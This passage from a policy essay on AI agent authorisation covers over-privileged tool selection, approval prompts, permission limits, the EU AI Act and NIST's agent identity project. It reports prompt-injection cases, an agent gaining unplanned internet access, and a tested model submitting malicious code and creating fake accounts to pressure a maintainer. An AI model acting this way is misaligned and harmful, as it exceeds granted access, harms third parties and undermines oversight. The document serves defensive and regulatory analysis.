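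The count of six may not replicate. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models. DeepSeek-v3.2's rate was 18.6%, down from 31.8% in the original study, and Llama-3.1-8B's was 12.9%, down from 55.9%, possibly because the two teams ran the models differently. Two more of the original six stayed above 30%, and Parkinson and colleagues didn't test the remaining two.

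The follow-up also tested labels showing how powerful each tool was. For Qwen3.5-397B, these cut the rate from 38.4% to 19.1%, but mostly because the agent tried all the ordinary tools once before turning to a powerful one. Also instructing the agent to prefer the least privilege raised the share of tasks it completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. That is a large gain for a few lines of text, but in almost half the tasks the agent still used a powerful tool or failed, so the most dangerous tools still need a block that the model can't override.

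General safety training doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It raised one small model's refusal rate from zero to 79.5%, but lowered its rate of over-privileged choices only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Another model made over-privileged choices more often after the training.

### Asking a person

When software can't tell what the user meant, it can ask a person for approval, but people who see many requests may stop reading them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This fits with Michael and Roesner's concern about frequent interruptions, but it doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes. If nearly all the requests were harmless, approving 93% of them would be reasonable. A better test would mix malicious requests with ordinary ones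 and count how many of the malicious ones people approved. Parkinson and colleagues list this as future work.

Surapani and colleagues would require fresh approval for every action they class as high-risk, such as a payment or a deletion. Parkinson and colleagues add that an action whose misuse can't be undone should need approval every time or be prohibited. Routine reads can go ahead with a narrowly scoped token and a log. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover several related calls, so that a person who has agreed to a delivery doesn't have to approve every step of it.

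The approval request also has to give the person enough information to decide, which "Allow this action?" does not. Surapani and colleagues propose showing the operation, its inputs, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the agent, and letting the person approve, refuse, narrow or edit the action. Parkinson and colleagues want the explanation to come from the system that issues the permissions, because an attacker who has misled the agent can also shape the agent's account of what it is doing.

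Grouping requests can reveal a pattern that an owner would miss in separate prompts. In a simulation by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent summarising public bug reports reads planted instructions to collect the user's private code. It requests access to one private repository a minute, and each request uses up part of a fixed budget. After eight requests, the system stops granting access and combines the rest into a single question for the owner. The owner then sees a request for 22 private repositories from an agent that is supposed to be reading public bug reports. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, so the simulation doesn't show how real owners would respond.

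While an action awaits approval, the system also has to hold back everything that depends on that approval. In Khan's tests, five frameworks let other actions in the same step continue during the pause. Whatever oversight the law may require, an approver needs the time and knowledge to disagree. A night-shift clerk with ten seconds to judge a change to a hospital's network won't add much protection.

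### Two incidents at expert organisations

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. A test network with no route to the real project would have protected the maintainer however the model behaved.

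In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An agent can make many calls in that time, so the emergency stop works better as a backup to the network limit than as a replacement for it.

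### How far simple limits go

A network limit is a simple permission check, and defenders of such checks can fairly say that advocates of more elaborate designs underrate them. In the AgentDojo comparison, Progent's permission policy stopped about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and task completion fell by only 4.5 percentage points. A token that could read just one repository would have prevented the GitHub leak that Parkinson and colleagues describe. Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS without any outright bans, because a ban written with the attacks in mind would have made the system look better than it was. A company has no such reason to avoid bans and can simply forbid its agent to delete backups.

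Parkinson and colleagues also describe a simple rule that addresses the danger in EchoLeak by forbidding any one session from combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. A session that has read private data is still treated as holding it after losing access, so an attacker can't get around the rule by waiting. The rule would probably have stopped the leak from Copilot. But it would also have stopped Copilot from using outside emails and internal files together to answer a question while it had any outward connection, which is much of what customers buy it for.

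Simple limits can therefore prevent many of the worst outcomes if an organisation accepts a less capable agent. CaMeL, KAIROS and the other additions are meant to keep the agent more useful at the same level of risk, but so far none of them combines CaMeL's near-zero attack rate with normal task completion. An organisation should remove every permission it can spare before it adds anything more complicated.

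Some uses would remain unsuitable even with all these controls. An agent shouldn't send large payments unattended to accounts it found in incoming messages, because the payment may be impossible to recover and an attacker would plant the account details. KAIROS let through about 17 of 629 attacks, which might be tolerable for calendar entries but not for payroll. The agent can still prepare the payment for a person to approve after checking the account through another channel.

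An AI agent is unsuitable for controlling machinery unsupervised where a wrong command could injure someone before anybody could review it. Holding the command for review doesn't help if the machine has to respond immediately, and Shajari's approach would depend on detecting the dangerous conditions before the agent acted on them. An agent could still recommend settings to an operator, or adjust them within a range enforced by separate safety equipment.

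Agents also shouldn't write freely to outsiders after reading both confidential records and strangers' messages. A hospital agent would do this if it answered patients' emails with access to everyone's records. Permission checks could allow each reply, and no existing control can reliably recognise what a paragraph of ordinary prose reveals. The hospital could remove most of the danger by checking the identity of the patient who wrote and giving the agent only that patient's records.

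## Whether law and procurement can compel adoption

The maintainers of an open framework could send every tool call through an authorisation check, but the open licence would let any developer delete the check. A law that regulated only the framework would therefore achieve little. Governments can instead regulate the organisations that use agents, since these organisations keep their legal duties even if they change the code. The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the companies that supply or use AI for particular purposes. Customers, auditors and insurers can also demand controls before they sign a contract.

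### Which agents does the AI Act cover?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways an AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The first is to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

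A LangGraph agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, because recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. The merchant's payment agent probably wouldn't be, even though an attacker could trick it into sending the takings to the wrong account. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so an agent can cause a company large losses without being legally high-risk.

The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as the supplier describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the Commission's draft, if a supplier presents an agent as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses are part of the agent's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent doing high-risk work such as screening CVs.

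DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, argues that a customer who chooses a high-risk use for a tool such as Microsoft Copilot defines the tool's purpose and may take on the provider's duties. The two firms' readings could put the duties on different companies. The Commission's guidelines won't settle this even in final form, because they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

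The Act is clearer about custom deployments. It treats a company that builds an AI system for its own use, under its own name, as the provider. An employer that built the applicant-ranking agent with LangGraph would therefore have the provider's duties, even if it deleted a check from its copy of LangGraph. Providers that supply the EU market are covered wherever they are based, under a rule reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

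### Open-source code

The EU AI Act generally exempts free and open-source AI systems, but the exemption ends when someone supplies one or puts it into service as a high-risk system. LangGraph on its own probably isn't an AI system under the Act, because it infers nothing until a developer connects a model.

The employer would get little help from LangGraph's maintainers. A high-risk provider must make written agreements with the suppliers of its tools and components, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, exempts anyone who publishes tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, under a free licence. A company selling the employer a closed permission engine would still have to sign such an agreement.

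Another rule requires the original supplier to hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and give access for testing when a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Breaking either rule can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller companies. Suppliers may respond by forbidding high-risk uses, which would deprive the customers who most need help of this information.

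### Logs, oversight and stop buttons

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the records must help to identify risks and to monitor the system both after its release and in operation. For most systems, the Article doesn't specify what each entry must contain. The employer's log might show that the agent rejected a candidate but omit the recruiter behind the request, the chain of delegation and the rule that allowed the action. Whether that satisfied the Act would depend on the level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose.

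Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the main conditions, which activemind.legal reproduces, overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system in a safe state. They must also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated results.

The Act requires that the agent can be stopped, but leaves the method to the provider. Some current frameworks would make stopping it difficult. In Khan's tests, a tool could finish its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The employer could solve this by running each tool in a separate process it can kill, sending every call through a gateway it can close, or limiting the agent to recommendations.

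The Act comes closest to an authorisation rule in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims. One of them, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, calls for built-in operational constraints, "where appropriate", that the system can't override. A rule at a gateway would meet that description, unlike a sentence in the agent's prompt. However, a recital guides interpretation and doesn't create a duty of its own.

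The Act also requires high-risk systems to have suitable cybersecurity. Since the July amendments, they can meet that requirement by satisfying the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of hardware and software products. Most of that law's duties start on 11 December 2027. It requires secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access, so it could affect the defaults of commercial agent products. It doesn't cover free software that nobody earns money from, and it puts only light duties on foundations that support open-source projects. Protection against unauthorised access might not stop an agent from misusing a tool it has permission to use.

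Harmonised standards could fill in the technical detail, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management for AI providers, in October 2026. The rest were still in development, so a company building an agent now has no harmonised standard to follow for logging or oversight.

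### The new dates

The July amendments postponed the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and moved the rules for regulated products to 2 August 2028. For machinery, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into separate EU legislation, which will also apply by August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mainly bought time and did little to fix what she regards as excessive demands on high-risk systems.

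A high-risk agent already in use on the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. An employer that introduces an applicant-ranking agent in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without meeting the new requirements. Agents change often, and it isn't obvious whether replacing the language model or adding a tool would count as a significant change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

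### NIST's project on agent identity

The United States has no national equivalent to the AI Act's high-risk rules, but NIST is considering a project that could influence practice. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed that the project show how existing standards can be used to identify agents, link them to the people they act for, control their permissions, log their actions and track the sources of their data.

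The paper suggests three uses to demonstrate. Office agents would manage calendars and draft policy documents, security agents would analyse threats and act on them, and software agents would write and deploy code. A mistaken deployment or security action can do serious damage, so the project extends beyond low-risk work. The paper also raises the questions of how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, for example when it infers a planned merger from harmless records.

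The project wouldn't cover systems that only generate text or retrieve documents, and its first stage would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources. It might later cover public-facing agents and those belonging to individuals. NIST plans to use commercially available products to build examples in its laboratories and publish a guide to them.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a NIST talk on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since shared a summary of the comments, but its web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the work as potential and invites further feedback. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) The next formal step is a draft project description. NIST also published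 a blog post in October on the design of agent identity systems, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), but the guide itself is probably some way off.

The enterprise focus doesn't exclude open frameworks. A company running LangGraph on its own servers is an enterprise, and NIST's list of standards includes SPIFFE and its open-source implementation. The focus does leave out people running OpenClaw on a laptop and services that receive requests from strangers' agents. *Re* (astral100, 2026), one of the responses, accepts the focus on companies but asks NIST to add decentralised identifiers, which suit agents in open networks. These would help a service recognise a stranger's agent, but they wouldn't check the commands OpenClaw runs.

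### Guidance, financial rules and the White House accord

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before deployment and to decide which actions need a person's approval. It is meant for companies that build their own agents and companies that buy them, but it is voluntary.

US cybersecurity guidance on tokens is also advisory. In September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. The guidelines, finalised with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026). Better revocation could reduce how long a credential stays valid after a task is cancelled, but secure tokens alone don't limit the size of a refund an agent can issue.

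Financial firms face stronger obligations because existing rules already apply to them. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to limit access to their systems to what approved work requires. The law was not written with agents in mind, but this duty covers them whether a firm built or bought them. In the United States, FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond the authority their users intended, and suggested restricting and tracking what agents do. The report adds no new rules, but FINRA's members already have to supervise their business.

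The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by only six companies. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the three large agent platforms, didn't sign. The standards might affect how the signatories run their own agents, but an employer that builds an agent with LangGraph has made no such commitment.

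| Measure | Does it bind? | Whom does it cover? | Does it reach custom deployments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Yes, if the use is high-risk |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, mainly from December 2027 | Makers of commercial hardware and software | Only if the maker supplies them to others |
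| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Yes, since January 2025 | Financial firms | Yes |
| NIST's agent project | No | Companies, as advice | Yes, but not individuals' agents at first |
| NIST and CISA's token guidance | Not by itself | Federal agencies and cloud providers, as advice | Only if the operator chooses to follow it |
| Singapore's framework | No | Organisations that deploy agents, as advice | Yes |
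| FINRA's oversight report | No, but FINRA's supervision rules do | US brokerage firms | Yes |
| White House accord | No, it is voluntary | Six technology companies | Not directly |

### Procurement, audit and insurance

A buyer can turn advice into an obligation by writing it into a contract. The US Defense Department does this with a set of NIST security controls, which many of its contractors must follow on their own systems. It could add a clause on agents without waiting for Congress, and the clause would apply to a contractor's custom agent as well as to a cloud product.

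Agencies could use AgentCore in AWS's government cloud for about three months before its policy engine arrived there, so public buyers apparently didn't make a built-in check on each call a general condition of purchase. The government also lacks some of what it might want to require. In August, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

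Private contracts can require smaller operators to adopt authorisation controls. Merchants that accept payment cards agree to follow the card industry's data security standard. Since March 2025, the standard has required them to give each software account only the access it needs. Choosing an open framework doesn't exempt a merchant. But the standard protects card data, so it may place few limits on a refund agent that sends only payment references to a processor.

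After the Trail of Bits audit, the developers of OpenClaw, an open agent, fixed the flaws they could act on but kept its default of running commands without approval. Auditors can check whether an agent follows a rule, but someone else usually has to set that rule.

Insurers have influenced companies' security before. After ransomware losses rose, many would only provide cover to companies that used multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, alleging that the company had claimed to use multi-factor login for administrative access but had used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

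Insurers could ask about agents' permissions in the same way. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), another response to NIST, proposes that agents need a safety certificate before they act in sensitive settings, and that insurers use the certificates in underwriting. Insurers may struggle to price the risk until they have more records of losses caused by agents. Procurement looks like the more effective way to compel adoption for now, because a buyer can specify a control and refuse to pay without it.

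### Controls that exist only on paper

Companies may respond to any of these demands with paperwork while their controls remain ineffective, as has happened under the Defense Department's rules. In January 2021 a contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 for its security controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. According to the US Justice Department, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. MORSECORP corrected the reported score in June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

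The same problem could arise under the AI Act. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance before putting the system into service. Outside bodies assess some systems. The July amendments created a category for these bodies that includes "Agentic AI", but the only Annex III uses listed for them are biometric. The employer would therefore assess its own applicant-ranking agent, although national authorities could investigate later.

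Logs don't fully solve this, because the company under investigation usually writes them. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the Commission's Futurium discussion site, argues that a regulator can read an ordinary agent log but can't check it independently, however detailed it is. Even if the agent can't alter the stored log, the operator may still control the storage.

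Defenders of regulation can reply that enforcement is easy to test. An auditor could ask the merchant's agent to refund $620 when the limit is $500, then try to reach the card processor without going through the gateway. Both attempts should fail. The auditor could also run the cancellation test that Surapani and colleagues propose. Khan's tests needed only small programs, so at least some of this work takes little effort.

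A contract could require the test results as well as the policy document. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within the authority that person delegated and allow someone to contest it afterwards. A buyer could ask for evidence of all three from a sample of real actions. The refund test has a clear pass mark, but no similar test can show that an agent will never leak a secret in ordinary prose.

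The auditor would also have to test the live system, and more than once. An AgentCore customer could pass the audit with its policy engine blocking forbidden calls, then switch the engine to log-only mode the next day. On a self-run system, a developer could delete the check in the next update. A contract could address both risks by requiring the operator to repeat the tests after every change and by letting the buyer run them without notice.
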